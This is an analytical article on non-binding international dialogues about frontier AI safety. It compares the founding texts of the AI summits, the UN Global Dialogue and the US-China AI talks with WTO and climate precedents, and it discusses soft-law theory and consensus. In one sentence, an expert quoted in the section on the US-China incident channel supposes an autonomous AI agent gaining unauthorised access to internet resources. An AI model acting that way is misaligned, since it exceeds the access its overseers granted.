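# Non-binding international dialogues on frontier AI safety: mandates, participation and durability

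## What a dialogue without a commitment to negotiate is

Non-binding international dialogues on frontier AI safety are official talks in which governments discuss the dangers of the most capable AI systems without taking on any legal duty. The governments have agreed to meet, study the problem and exchange views, but not to negotiate rules, now or later. Most official international talks on these systems since 2023 have been of this kind, including a series of summits, a forum at the United Nations and a channel between the United States and China.

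The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has run first a study body and then a drafting body on AI. In 2019 its governments set up an ad hoc committee to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. The committee held consultations, wrote a feasibility study and finished its work at the end of 2021. If the governments had disliked the study, they could have shelved it without breaking a promise. In 2022 a new committee began work with instructions to draft the framework. Its delegates negotiated the wording, and the governments adopted a convention in May 2024. The convention covers respect for human rights and a ban on discrimination, among other things, according to *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen*, a report in the Swiss newspaper Blick.

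A body's mandate is the instruction that founds it and sets out its task. A body with an educative mandate studies, exchanges views or builds understanding without drafting rules, while one with a negotiating mandate drafts a text for governments to adopt. The Council of Europe's first committee had an educative mandate, but it was close to a negotiating one because the governments had asked the committee about law. The US–China talks on AI are further from a negotiating mandate, since none of their stated aims involves drafting. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) reports how US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, described those aims on 10 November 2026. The two sides want to guard against shared risks, "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and exchange best practices for testing advanced models before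 release.

Ten days later President Trump told reporters that he and Xi Jinping were "going to do some joint guardrails". According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody had announced what the guardrails would look like or when the two countries would negotiate them. A negotiating mandate would require the two governments to instruct somebody to write a text, which a remark to reporters does not do.

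Some bodies have no founding text. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy briefing for governments, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) use "mandate" more loosely, to mean a forum's authority and legitimacy to take up certain issues. They accept that a mandate can be implicit, but think it is stronger when the participating countries have explicitly agreed to it. The AI summits have a mandate in this sense, even though they have no charter.

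A text is non-binding if a government can ignore it without breaking any law. Ignoring it may still embarrass the government or annoy others that kept their word, and that is sometimes enough pressure to make it comply. Some understandings have no text at all. After the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Outsiders therefore have no wording to check, and either side can later give a different account of what was agreed.

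A dialogue, in the sense used here, involves no promise to bargain over rules, but its participants may still bargain. Blick reports that Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, which hosts the next AI summit, wants that summit to end in a joint declaration for the following one to develop further. Officials may well haggle over the declaration's wording as they would over a treaty's, even though it will bind nobody.

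Many international bodies decide by consensus, which is easier to reach than unanimity because a decision passes unless a member present objects. Under explicit consensus, negotiations start only if the members positively agree to start them, so any one member can prevent them by withholding its agreement. A reluctant government can therefore block negotiations without objecting in front of the other members, which ordinary consensus would require it to do.

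Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones at the time. Velasco and colleagues use the term "advanced AI", which also includes specialised systems. The systems that both terms cover change as AI advances. The models at the frontier when the first summit met in 2023 have long since fallen behind it, so a body with a mandate on frontier AI has to deal with new systems even if nobody amends the mandate. A frontier developer is a company that builds frontier AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

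### The four official AI dialogues

| Dialogue | Start | Who may attend | Who sets the agenda | How often it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | November 2023, Bletchley Park | Governments, companies and others whom the host invites | The host government | Every 6 to 16 months, counting the Geneva summit due in June 2027 |
| Institute network | November 2024, San Francisco | Government AI safety and security institutes of the members | The member institutes | At irregular intervals |
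| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | July 2026, Geneva | All 193 UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | Two co-chairs, after consultations | Two sessions so far planned: July 2026 and May 2027 |
| US–China AI dialogue | September 2026, United States | Officials of the two governments | The two governments jointly | Second round set for 27 November 2026, no known schedule after that |

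None of the four dialogues is based on a treaty. The summits continue because governments keep volunteering to host them. ANI (2026), in *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva*, reported the handover from India to Switzerland, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. The host controls the agenda, and the Swiss cabinet has already set the strategic direction of the Geneva meeting, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

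Washington and Beijing have to settle more between themselves. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that their teams held several rounds of contact over the agenda, participants and topics of the November session. They had held the first session within their existing trade consultations, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two governments also use different names for the talks. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while a Chinese spokesperson preferred "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" (彭, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

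States that have the right to attend also may not all do so. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 193 member states took part in the UN's first session, but on the opening day *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (La Télé, 2026) put attendance at several thousand people from more than 170 countries.

### Official and unofficial talks

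In official talks, people speak for their governments. Academics, company scientists and retired officials also meet across borders to discuss AI safety, and diplomats call such meetings track II. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) give the usual test in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers: everyone understands that participants are speaking in a personal capacity, even if they have close contacts in government.

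One set of recommendations for track II dialogues is to encourage joint truth-seeking over negotiation, keep confidential who said what, and invite mainly people with a technical background. This advice would suit few ministers, and it comes with the caveat that meetings between governments might inevitably involve more negotiation than is desirable in track II. Scientists at a track II meeting can think aloud because nobody will hold their countries to what they say, but for the same reason they cannot promise that their countries will do anything.

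The line between official and unofficial dialogues is not clear-cut. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to be closer to their government, on average, than Americans are to theirs. They see a precedent in the Soviet participants at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Companies also now attend official talks. Tanner and colleagues report that national leaders held a working lunch with technology executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, after France had invited the heads of several AI companies. The lunch was still official because the presidents and prime ministers attended in their official capacity.

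Velasco and colleagues propose a "Track 1" and a "Track 2" for the AI summits, meaning a core group on advanced AI and a wider group on its public benefits. Governments would take part in both, so the terms don't carry their usual diplomatic meanings of official and unofficial talks. The subject here is official talks, whichever group they would fall under.

### Four ways such a body can end up

A study body can lead to negotiations, as the Council of Europe's did. This happens when the members conclude that they want rules and either rewrite the body's mandate or set up a second body to draft them.

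A dialogue can also continue and produce something useful short of rules, such as a shared scientific report, a method for testing models or an emergency hotline. Velasco and colleagues credit the first two AI summits with commissioning the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, with voluntary commitments from leading companies to adopt safety frameworks, and with the founding of national AI safety institutes, including those in the UK and US. They are hardly neutral, since Yoshua Bengio, who chaired that report, co-wrote the briefing, and the group drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits.

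In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggests that the limited results of the September 2026 summit between Washington and Beijing may be close to the most their relationship can support. He still thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence between them.

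A dialogue without a commitment to negotiate can also continue with little effect. Delegates read out statements and set the date of the next meeting, but no ministry or company does anything differently. Insiders as well as outsiders can find this hard to tell apart from useful work. In July 2026 a group of policy experts met behind closed doors to discuss the UN Global Dialogue's first session. Tanner and colleagues record that several of them took an optimistic view, while others found the discussion abstract and the path forward unclear.

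The remaining possibility is that the dialogue lapses. Governments may abolish the body or let its mandate run out. They may also stop calling meetings, leaving a dormant body that still exists but produces nothing. The UN Global Dialogue will lapse in May 2027 without a new decision. Tanner and colleagues report that the General Assembly has so far given it a mandate for only one more session, although the scientific panel that informs it has a three-year remit.

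A body can move from one of these conditions to another. It may idle for years and then become a negotiation after an accident or a change of government.

A body's survival is a poor guide to its usefulness. The Council of Europe's study committee lasted about two years, and it stopped because a drafting committee took over. The AI summits have hosts lined up until 2028, which is good evidence that governments like hosting them but no evidence that any developer tests a model differently as a result. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which includes a reporting framework for AI developers, is harder to judge. The framework received an update in May 2026, but in June the G7 leaders left the process out of their texts, as Tanner and colleagues observe. The process is clearly still active, but judging its usefulness would require knowing whether anybody acts on the reports.

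A dialogue's survival is also much easier to measure than its usefulness. Survival can be judged from the date of the last meeting and whether there will be another, but judging usefulness requires guessing what would have happened without the dialogue. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, for example, companies promised to present frameworks for managing severe risks. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023, so the summit did not prompt those two, though it may have helped prompt the frameworks of companies that followed.

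How often governments use an arrangement is also not enough to judge its value. Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI accidents. It could go unused for years and then prove useful in a single emergency, or it could exist on paper and fail when needed. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

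A dialogue can even do more harm than good. Guest and colleagues warn that safety meetings might spread technical insights about building more powerful systems, or leave participants more eager to race than to be cautious. They were writing about unofficial meetings, but officials and their technical advisers could make the same mistakes. A government under pressure to regulate can also cite official talks as a reason to wait.

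Frontier AI is hard to address in talks of this kind because a few companies hold most of the knowledge and their systems change markedly between annual meetings. The two leading states, the United States and China, are also rivals. They have roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to UN panel figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. The day after the Shenzhen summit closed, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new US curbs on AI chips among the strains on the two countries' détente.

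## What the founding texts commit governments to

Governments had agreed to hold talks without committing to negotiate long before AI was the subject. When the trade ministers of the World Trade Organization (WTO) met in Singapore in December 1996, they disagreed over whether the organisation should make rules on foreign investment and on competition between companies. As a compromise, they set up two working groups to study the subjects, in paragraph 20 of their declaration. In December 2005, the parties to the UN's climate convention opened a dialogue on long-term cooperation, again without agreeing to negotiate.

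The founding texts on AI begin with the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at the first AI summit in November 2023. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution that set up the UN Global Dialogue. The United States and China each issued a statement on the dialogue between them after Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026.

### The texts compared

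| Clause | WTO, 1996 | Climate, 2005 | Bletchley, 2023 | UN, 2025 | US and China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Examine (investment); study issues and identify areas for further consideration (competition) | Exchange experience and analyse strategies | Identify shared risks, understand them scientifically, build policies at home | Discuss cooperation and share best practices | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
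| Without-prejudice clause | Yes | Yes | None | None | None |
| Starting negotiations | Only by explicit consensus | The dialogue itself may not open any on new commitments | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Membership | All WTO members | All parties to the convention | No rule | All UN member states, with a part for companies, researchers and civil society | The two governments |
| Agenda | Issues raised by members (competition); no rule (investment) | Four themes, plus views sent in by the parties | Two broad themes | A list of themes; two co-chairs | No rule |
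| Output | No set form | Reports by two facilitators | No set form | Summary by the co-chairs | No set form |
| Review or end | Decision after two years on how to proceed | At most four workshops; last report in December 2007 | None; another meeting in 2024 | Sessions planned for 2026 and 2027 only | None; next exchange in November 2026 |
| Secretariat | The WTO's | The convention's | None | The UN's | None |

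### Verbs of purpose

In the WTO's *Singapore Ministerial Declaration* (1996), ministers asked one group to examine "the relationship between trade and investment" without indicating what should follow. They asked a second group to study competition issues and identify "any areas that may merit further consideration". This gave supporters of competition rules a result to work towards, since finding that a subject merits consideration partly makes the case for negotiating on it. The investment group could have continued its examination for decades without completing its task or failing at it, because its instructions specified no result.

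Washington and Beijing chose an even weaker verb, "exchange views", which any meeting between their delegations would satisfy, whatever they said. The signatories at Bletchley agreed to do more, including building national policies to deal with the risks, but they let each country decide how to do so and assigned nobody to check.

A group with a mandate only to study an issue can still discuss whether to have rules on it. The WTO investment group had no authority to draft rules, but it worked from a checklist by its chair that included, under the fourth and last heading, the "advantages and disadvantages of entering into bilateral, regional and multilateral rules on investment". The members knew that this was delicate. They made a separate decision in June 1997 about when to work on that heading, and the checklist placed it after the economics and the review of existing agreements.

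The word "educative" was applied to mandates of this kind only later, and paragraph 20 contains no form of it. The investment group used a similar word in its report of December 1998, two years after Singapore, when it recommended that it should "continue the educational work that it has been undertaking". The label may have suited both camps. Opponents of investment rules could take it to mean that nobody was drafting any, and supporters could hope that the discussions would persuade the other participants.

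### The without-prejudice clause

A without-prejudice clause lets governments attend a discussion without accepting where it might lead. The WTO ministers agreed that the groups' work "shall not prejudge whether negotiations will be initiated in the future". The UNFCCC's *Dialogue pour une action concertée à long terme* (2005) contains a broader clause, under which the dialogue is without prejudice to any future negotiations, commitments, process, framework or mandate under the convention.

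The clause protects both governments that oppose rules and those that want them. Opponents can send a delegation without being told later that their presence amounted to agreement in principle, while supporters can join the study and still demand negotiations the following year, because they have not accepted the study as a substitute. The clause is probably easy to agree on, even when little else is, because neither side has to give anything up.

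The climate parties also described the dialogue as an open and non-binding exchange of views, information and ideas, and decided that it would not open negotiations leading to new commitments. This limit applies even if participants later want to use the dialogue to negotiate. The same governments can still negotiate elsewhere, which the without-prejudice clause expressly allows for.

Careful drafting can protect a government's formal position, but it cannot stop other governments from claiming that agreement has gone further than the text says. Khor (1996), in *Will WTO Competition End Oligopolies?*, gives an example from the Singapore conference, where developing countries agreed to a study that prejudged nothing. At the end of the conference, Leon Brittan, the European trade commissioner, welcomed what he called the recognition by developed and developing countries alike that better competition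 rules were essential to a prosperous world economy. Khor, a critic of the rich countries' position, objected that this contradicted the declaration. He was right about the wording, but the study clause gave nobody a way to make Brittan withdraw the remark.

None of the AI texts has such a clause. The Bletchley signatories founded no body, so they had little to guard against. The US and Chinese statements devote about three sentences each to AI, and perhaps neither government thought that an exchange of views could become a negotiation. Because the clause is missing, President Trump did not contradict either statement when he spoke in November of joint guardrails, and a Chinese or American official who would rather not discuss guardrails has no agreed sentence to cite.

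### Why explicit consensus is stronger than silence

Paragraph 20 ends with the most restrictive wording in any of the five. Any negotiations on multilateral rules in the two areas would take place "only after an explicit consensus decision is taken among WTO Members".

If the ministers had left this out, the WTO's ordinary consensus rule would have applied. That rule allows a vote when consensus fails, although the members have almost never held one. A member opposed to investment rules would have had to be present when the decision was made, understand what was being decided and object. It would also have had to trust that nobody would call a vote.

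Those were substantial demands on a poor country. Khor reports that the developing countries' understaffed missions in Geneva were busy with other negotiations and had not paid adequate attention to the competition proposals or worked out their implications. In September 1996 many of their diplomats did not expect the subject to get such priority at Singapore. A government in that position benefits greatly from a rule under which its silence blocks a negotiation rather than allowing it.

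When a dialogue's founding text is silent on a point, the effect of that silence depends on the dialogue's parent body. The parties to the climate convention, for example, have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, which a determined chair can interpret loosely. In Cancún in 2010, the conference's president declared a set of decisions adopted while Bolivia was still objecting. That would have been much harder if the rules had required every party's positive agreement.

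Silence offers less protection in the General Assembly, because the Assembly can vote. In December 2016 it voted 113 to 35 to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, with the United States, Russia, Britain and France among those voting against. A majority could likewise move from the UN Global Dialogue to a negotiation on AI without the consent of the countries that build the most capable systems. It could not make those countries ratify the result, which limits this power. Still, a government that dislikes AI rules has more reason to be wary of discussion at the UN than opponents of investment rules had at the WTO.

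Washington and Beijing can only negotiate with each other if both want to, so a rule of explicit consensus would add nothing to their bilateral statements.

The WTO clause has gaps too. It covers only multilateral rules, so governments could still sign bilateral investment treaties outside the organisation. The ministers also did not define "explicit", which left room for a later argument about what a member must do to give its agreement. And because the clause requires every member's agreement, each government has a veto it can trade for concessions on an unrelated subject.

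### Members, agenda and output

The climate parties took the most care over who would run their talks. On 9 December 2005 the conference's president circulated a revised proposal, the UNFCCC's *Dialogue on long-term cooperative action to address climate change* (2005), and the parties adopted the decision at a plenary meeting held that day and the next. Two facilitators would lead the dialogue, one chosen by the industrialised countries with duties under the convention and the other by the remaining parties. All parties could attend. The four themes were sustainable development, adaptation to climate change, technology, and the use of markets. Governments had until 15 April 2006 to submit their first views on what to discuss.

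Sharing the chair between two people prevents either camp from steering the agenda alone, and the UN Global Dialogue similarly has co-chairs. In the climate case, the facilitators also wrote the output, a report on the discussions that had to include the parties' differing views. Delegates must agree on every line of a joint declaration, but not of a report that two people write in their own names. That spares them weeks of negotiation, but it also lets any government disown the result.

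The secretariat's role is mostly administrative. The climate secretariat was to organise up to four workshops, and in the same decision the parties acknowledged that this would require extra money and encouraged one another to donate it. Still, an office that books rooms, circulates papers and pays for delegates from poorer countries to attend can keep a dialogue going when ministers lose interest. The AI summits have no such office, and neither does the US–China dialogue as the two statements describe it.

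While drafting the resolution, governments disagreed over who should take part in the UN Global Dialogue. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) tracks the changes between drafts. In the first revision, companies, researchers and civil society would take part throughout the dialogue. The second restricted them to a single plenary segment and limited the dialogue's scope to non-military uses of AI. China and the G77, the main bloc of developing countries, were still not ready to support the draft. They wanted governments to have the leading role and poorer countries to get help with their own AI policies and laws.

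Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights in digital policy, called the second revision a clear regression. It had been campaigning for a bigger role for organisations like itself, so this criticism was to be expected. Its point about scope is harder to dismiss, because many AI systems have both civilian and military uses, and a delegate who doesn't want to discuss one of them at the UN can call it a military matter.

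### Review dates and end dates

Paragraph 20 also sets a deadline: the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministers' meetings, would "determine after two years how the work of each body should proceed". A date like this puts the question on an agenda, so even reluctant members have to choose between continuing, changing and stopping. Under an open-ended mandate, somebody has to raise the question unprompted, which means telling colleagues that their group is not worth their time. Few diplomats volunteer to do that, and it is easier to stop calling meetings. The body then becomes dormant without anyone deciding that it should.

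The easiest response to a review, however, is to continue the work. The investment group recommended this in December 1998. Under its proposed wording, the General Council would keep reviewing the work but with no set date, so the original deadline would have forced only one decision.

A review date is also weaker than an end date. If the General Council had failed to agree after two years, nothing in paragraph 20 would have closed the WTO groups, so their opponents would have had to win agreement to end them. Supporters of the UN Global Dialogue, by contrast, have to find the votes to continue it beyond May 2027. The General Assembly will have an occasion to consider the dialogue's future in its session starting in September 2027, when it is due to review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments called for the dialogue.

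The climate parties chose something in between. They allowed at most four workshops and asked for a final report at the December 2007 conference, after which the facilitators would have no work left, but they did not require anyone to decide on the dialogue's future. The timing was more useful than a deadline between conferences because only the conference could start a negotiation.

Washington and Beijing agreed only to hold the next exchange. After that, either government could let the dialogue lapse without breaking any commitment in the September statements.

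### The two statements of September 2026

The White House published the American text, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on a Friday evening in Washington. Xinhua followed on Saturday with the Chinese list of results, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), in which AI is the seventh of eight items.

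*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes the American and Chinese passages, which match almost word for word. Both sides want "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a communication channel for incidents. In the American version the two countries have already "established" the dialogue, while in the Chinese one they "agree on the establishment" of it. The next exchange was to happen "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. China's commerce ministry gave a third version, before the end of November, in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Read strictly, the American wording could make a session on 27 November late, but all three versions probably describe the same plan.

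The name is a more substantial difference. Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* relays the White House's claim that the two countries had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for applicable technologies. The Chinese list contains no such agreement and refers to AI throughout. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, a Chinese spokesperson responded that Beijing attached importance to the American position and respected Washington's wording, which was a courteous way of not adopting it. For now the two names refer to the same technologies, but the difference could matter beyond protocol if anyone came to argue about scope, since in ordinary English superintelligence means a system far more capable than people, and almost nothing that has gone wrong so far would involve one.

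Neither statement identifies who is in charge. The commerce ministry separately named Vice Premier He Lifeng as Bessent's counterpart, a role he already holds in the trade consultations. The AI talks thus have experienced sponsors and a place in an existing calendar, but they may also suffer if the two governments clash over tariffs.

The statements do not define an incident either, and experts interviewed by VOA differed on what would count as one. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included both deliberate attacks using AI and research accidents. Unauthorised access that harmed nobody would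 call for a warning in Triolo's view but perhaps not in Chan's.

The governments also had not filled in the practical details by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Chinese list mentions a separate plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but does not link it to the AI channel. An incident that began with a civilian company's model and reached a military network could fall under either arrangement or both.

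### One clause, three readings

A founding text is evidence of what governments could agree to write down, but they may not act on it. In Singapore, doubts about whether they would arose within hours. Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong had wanted the competition group to look at anti-dumping duties, which countries impose on imports they consider unfairly cheap. Developing countries liked the idea too, because the United States and Europe often used such duties against their exports. Khor reports that developing countries saw the requirement to study issues raised by members as one of their safeguards, since any member could then raise anti-dumping.

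Just after the closing ceremony, a Japanese journalist asked Charlene Barshefsky, the acting US trade representative, about paragraph 20. She replied that anti-dumping laws were "not on the table", for the United States or for Europe. India's ambassador to the WTO, S. Narayanan, told another press conference that the phrase "including anti-competitive practices" did cover such measures, and that the United States had agreed to it. Brittan did not mention the subject in his own statement. Asked what would happen if members interpreted the text differently, Narayanan said that negotiators sometimes used "constructive ambiguity" and usually found a way to agree on a group's terms of reference. Paragraph 20 itself did not settle whose interpretation the working group would follow.

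## Theory and laboratory experiments on talk without commitment

A clause such as paragraph 20 postpones the argument over rules, but its wording doesn't show whether years of study will bring governments closer to negotiating. Scholars of international relations have offered reasons to expect either outcome. Economists have tested a smaller question in the laboratory by letting students make non-binding promises to each other and recording what the students then did with their money.

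### How talk could prepare a negotiation

Lawyers use the term soft law for codes, declarations and guidelines that governments agree on without binding themselves fully. A standard way to grade such arrangements is by how strongly they oblige states, how precise their rules are, and how far they let third parties, such as courts, interpret and apply them. A treaty with its own court ranks high on all three, and an exchange of views ranks low.

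Soft arrangements are easier to reach than treaties. They rarely need parliamentary approval, and they leave national authorities more control, which matters most on subjects related to security. A government can also change its position as it learns more. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, argue that states choose soft law when they are unsure whether the rules they write will still suit them later. Governments could therefore begin with a soft arrangement, learn what kind of rule they need and then make it binding.

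This argument fits a non-binding code better than it fits a dialogue. Governments can try out a code's rules and later copy the ones that worked into a treaty. An exchange of views offers no rules to try out, so governments can learn only from the discussion itself.

Discussion may nevertheless change what governments want. Officials who face a new technical problem often don't know where their country's interests lie, so they turn to specialists. Political scientists call a network of such specialists an epistemic community if its members share beliefs about what causes the problem, agree on how to test claims about it and favour broadly the same policies. When advisers in several capitals belong to one network, their governments may reach compatible positions before bargaining starts. A dialogue can help by introducing the advisers to each other and giving their advice official standing.

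AI specialists fit that description only in part. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, notes that experts disagree about how likely or how near a loss of human control over AI is. It also describes testing models for dangerous abilities as an immature science. Changing a test's wording can change the result considerably, and nobody can list in advance every way a system could do harm. Without an agreed test, a minister who prefers not to act can usually find a respected expert who supports that choice.

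### How talk could replace it

A minister whose voters worry about AI can easily and publicly show that the government takes the problem seriously by attending an international summit, after which demand for a law may ease. The talks also take up the time of the few officials who understand the subject. Talks can delay a national law even when a government acts in good faith, because one that expects common rules to emerge has good reason to hold back its own bill until it knows what they will be.

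Wide membership makes ambitious rules harder to reach. If all members must accept the same rule, it can be no stricter than the least willing of them will tolerate, so admitting another government can lower that limit but cannot raise it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that governments can soften this trade-off between breadth and depth considerably by admitting members in sequence. The keenest states first agree on demanding rules among themselves, and others join later. The evidence comes from the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

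Two years earlier, the same three scholars had suspected that states mostly keep their agreements because many agreements require little more than governments would have done anyway. If so, a good record of compliance would show only that the promises were modest.

The advice to start with the keenest states is weaker for frontier AI, because the United States and China have most of the computing power and an agreement that left out either of them would cover only part of the problem. It may be more useful to start with two powerful states, even if they are reluctant. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, mention that the joint US–Chinese announcement on emissions is commonly read as an attempt to spur less motivated governments before a global conference.

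The trade-off also depends on everyone having to accept the same rule. If each government can set its own level of effort, a hesitant newcomer doesn't directly hold the others back. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each country chooses its own pledge, though it may not choose a demanding one.

A dialogue largely avoids the trade-off between broad participation and legal ambition because it has no rule to weaken. The UN could open its Global Dialogue to all 193 member states with little loss of legal ambition, since the discussion had none. The trade-off would arise later if those states tried to write something binding.

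### What would tell the two apart

Governments that are already inclined to negotiate are also more inclined to hold talks, so a dialogue may have contributed nothing to a treaty that follows it. A dialogue that is not followed by a treaty may still have helped, because the members might have been even further apart without the talks.

Looking at supporters and opponents of rules separately is more informative. If talk prepares for negotiation, participating governments that initially opposed rules should soften their opposition more than similar governments that stayed away. Their delegates would likely receive new instructions, or their officials would start using the dialogue's definitions at home. If talk replaces negotiation, governments that wanted rules should stop pressing for them in other forums, or shelve a domestic bill and give the dialogue as the reason.

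In the same body, an opponent might soften slightly while three supporters lose interest, leaving the prospects for a negotiation worse than before. An accident could change every government's mind at once, whether or not that government had attended any talks, so changes that come before an accident are better evidence of the talks' effect.

### Membership, scope and flexibility

Research known as rational design starts from the assumption that governments shape international bodies deliberately to deal with the problems they face. It predicts that governments uncertain about how the world works will build in flexibility, such as review dates and exit clauses. Governments unsure what others want should restrict membership, because an entry condition that requires some sacrifice reveals who is serious. More participants should lead to a wider scope, since more subjects give more opportunities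 for trades, but less flexibility, since reopening a bargain among many parties is slow and difficult.

This reasoning favours bodies that require some investment to join over open forums. A government has to set up and staff an AI institute to participate meaningfully in the institute network. It only has to send a delegate to attend the UN Global Dialogue, so attendance reveals little about its intentions. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the UN aims to include countries that have no frontier developers and would otherwise have no say.

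The claim about scope helps to explain the dispute over the UN resolution. China and the G77 sought help with national AI policies, a benefit that could persuade governments without frontier AI to accept rules about it. Confining the talks to safety would have ruled out that exchange. The United States and China also link AI with other subjects, by holding their AI talks alongside trade consultations. The number of parties cannot explain this linkage, since there are only two, but rational design theorists also expect linkage when parties disagree over who should gain most, as these two do.

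Agreements on frontier AI need to be unusually flexible. Most of the proposed treaties that Scholefield and colleagues review would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable models through. One proposal would have states meet at least once a year to revise the threshold. Heim and Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, would revise it as often as every couple of months.

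Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how governments should get out of a binding limit on training computation. He expects their assessments of AI's risks and benefits to change faster than in other fields, so he thinks they will want a plausible way out. His example is a fixed-term agreement between China and the NATO countries, during which a new organisation would work out when developers could safely go further. A government could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

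Finke bases the four-month notice period on construction speed. If a country outside the agreement started building a data centre to catch up, the members would need time to respond, and the fastest such project so far took about four months. Nearly three quarters of the 86 international agreements he uses for comparison have notice periods at least as long. His figure depends on construction speeds that may soon be out of date, which tends to support his wider point.

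These recommendations conflict when a body is large. Rules need frequent revision when there is uncertainty, but 193 governments could hardly renegotiate a technical threshold every two months. Governments can avoid the conflict by agreeing on the principle and letting a small expert body set the number. EU legislators did this when they made the AI Office responsible for updating the computation threshold in the EU's AI law. A dialogue with no rules to update is flexible only in the sense that its members may do as they like.

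Rational design theory is of limited help in deciding whether talk prepares the way for rules or replaces them. It explains a body's form by its members' aims, and delay can be one of those aims. A government that hopes to learn before it commits itself and one that hopes never to commit could both want an open-ended exchange of views.

### The arithmetic of consensus

The effect of the number of members is easiest to see under a rule that lets any member prevent negotiations. Suppose each member independently has a 2% chance of doing so. Negotiations start only if nobody does, which has a probability of 0.98ⁿ for n members. The 2% is illustrative and not based on evidence, so the table also gives results for 1% and 5%.

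| Number of members | 1% chance that each blocks | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, as in the US–China dialogue | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| 29, as at Bletchley (28 countries and the EU) | 75% | 56% | 23% |
| 193, as at the UN | 14% | 2% | below 0.01% |

Members that are individually almost certain to agree can thus be collectively almost certain to fail. For an even chance of starting negotiations among 193 members, each would have to block with a probability of no more than about 0.36%. (The UN General Assembly could avoid the problem by voting.)

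Governments have allies, negotiate in blocs and watch what others do before they take a position, so their decisions are not independent. If the 193 states formed five blocs, and each bloc always decided as one, the probability that negotiations start would be 0.98⁵, or 90%. If all 193 always decided together, it would be 98%. Assuming independence therefore understates the probability of negotiations among governments that tend to agree with each other.

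Governments with similar interests will mostly be alike in whether they would object if they had to, and this matters more than which of them actually objects. Several reluctant governments may leave the objecting to one of them and escape the blame, but a government that keeps quiet only because another has objected would speak up if the other gave in.

The assumption that every member is equally likely to block errs in the other direction, overstating the chance that negotiations start. Suppose 29 members have an average blocking probability of 2%, but only one of them would ever block. That member blocks with probability 58%, so negotiations start 42% of the time, compared with 56% if all members were equally likely to block. Governments surely also differ in their reluctance over AI rules, and a body that includes the most reluctant one may gain little from having few other members.

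Requiring explicit consensus probably makes each member more likely to block a decision, since a member can do so just by staying silent. Under that rule, WTO members never agreed to negotiate on investment or competition.

### What conversation does in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments on cooperation mostly use social dilemmas, games in which each player earns more by holding back, whatever the others do, but all earn less if everyone holds back than if everyone cooperates. Economists call communication in these games cheap talk when it costs nothing and does not change the payoff from any action. Purely selfish players have no reason to believe such talk.

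People still cooperate much more after talking. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 measurements of the effect and found an average of d = 1.01, where d is the difference between the group averages divided by the spread of individual results. If results follow a bell curve, this means the average person in a group that talked cooperates more than about 84% of the people in groups that did not.

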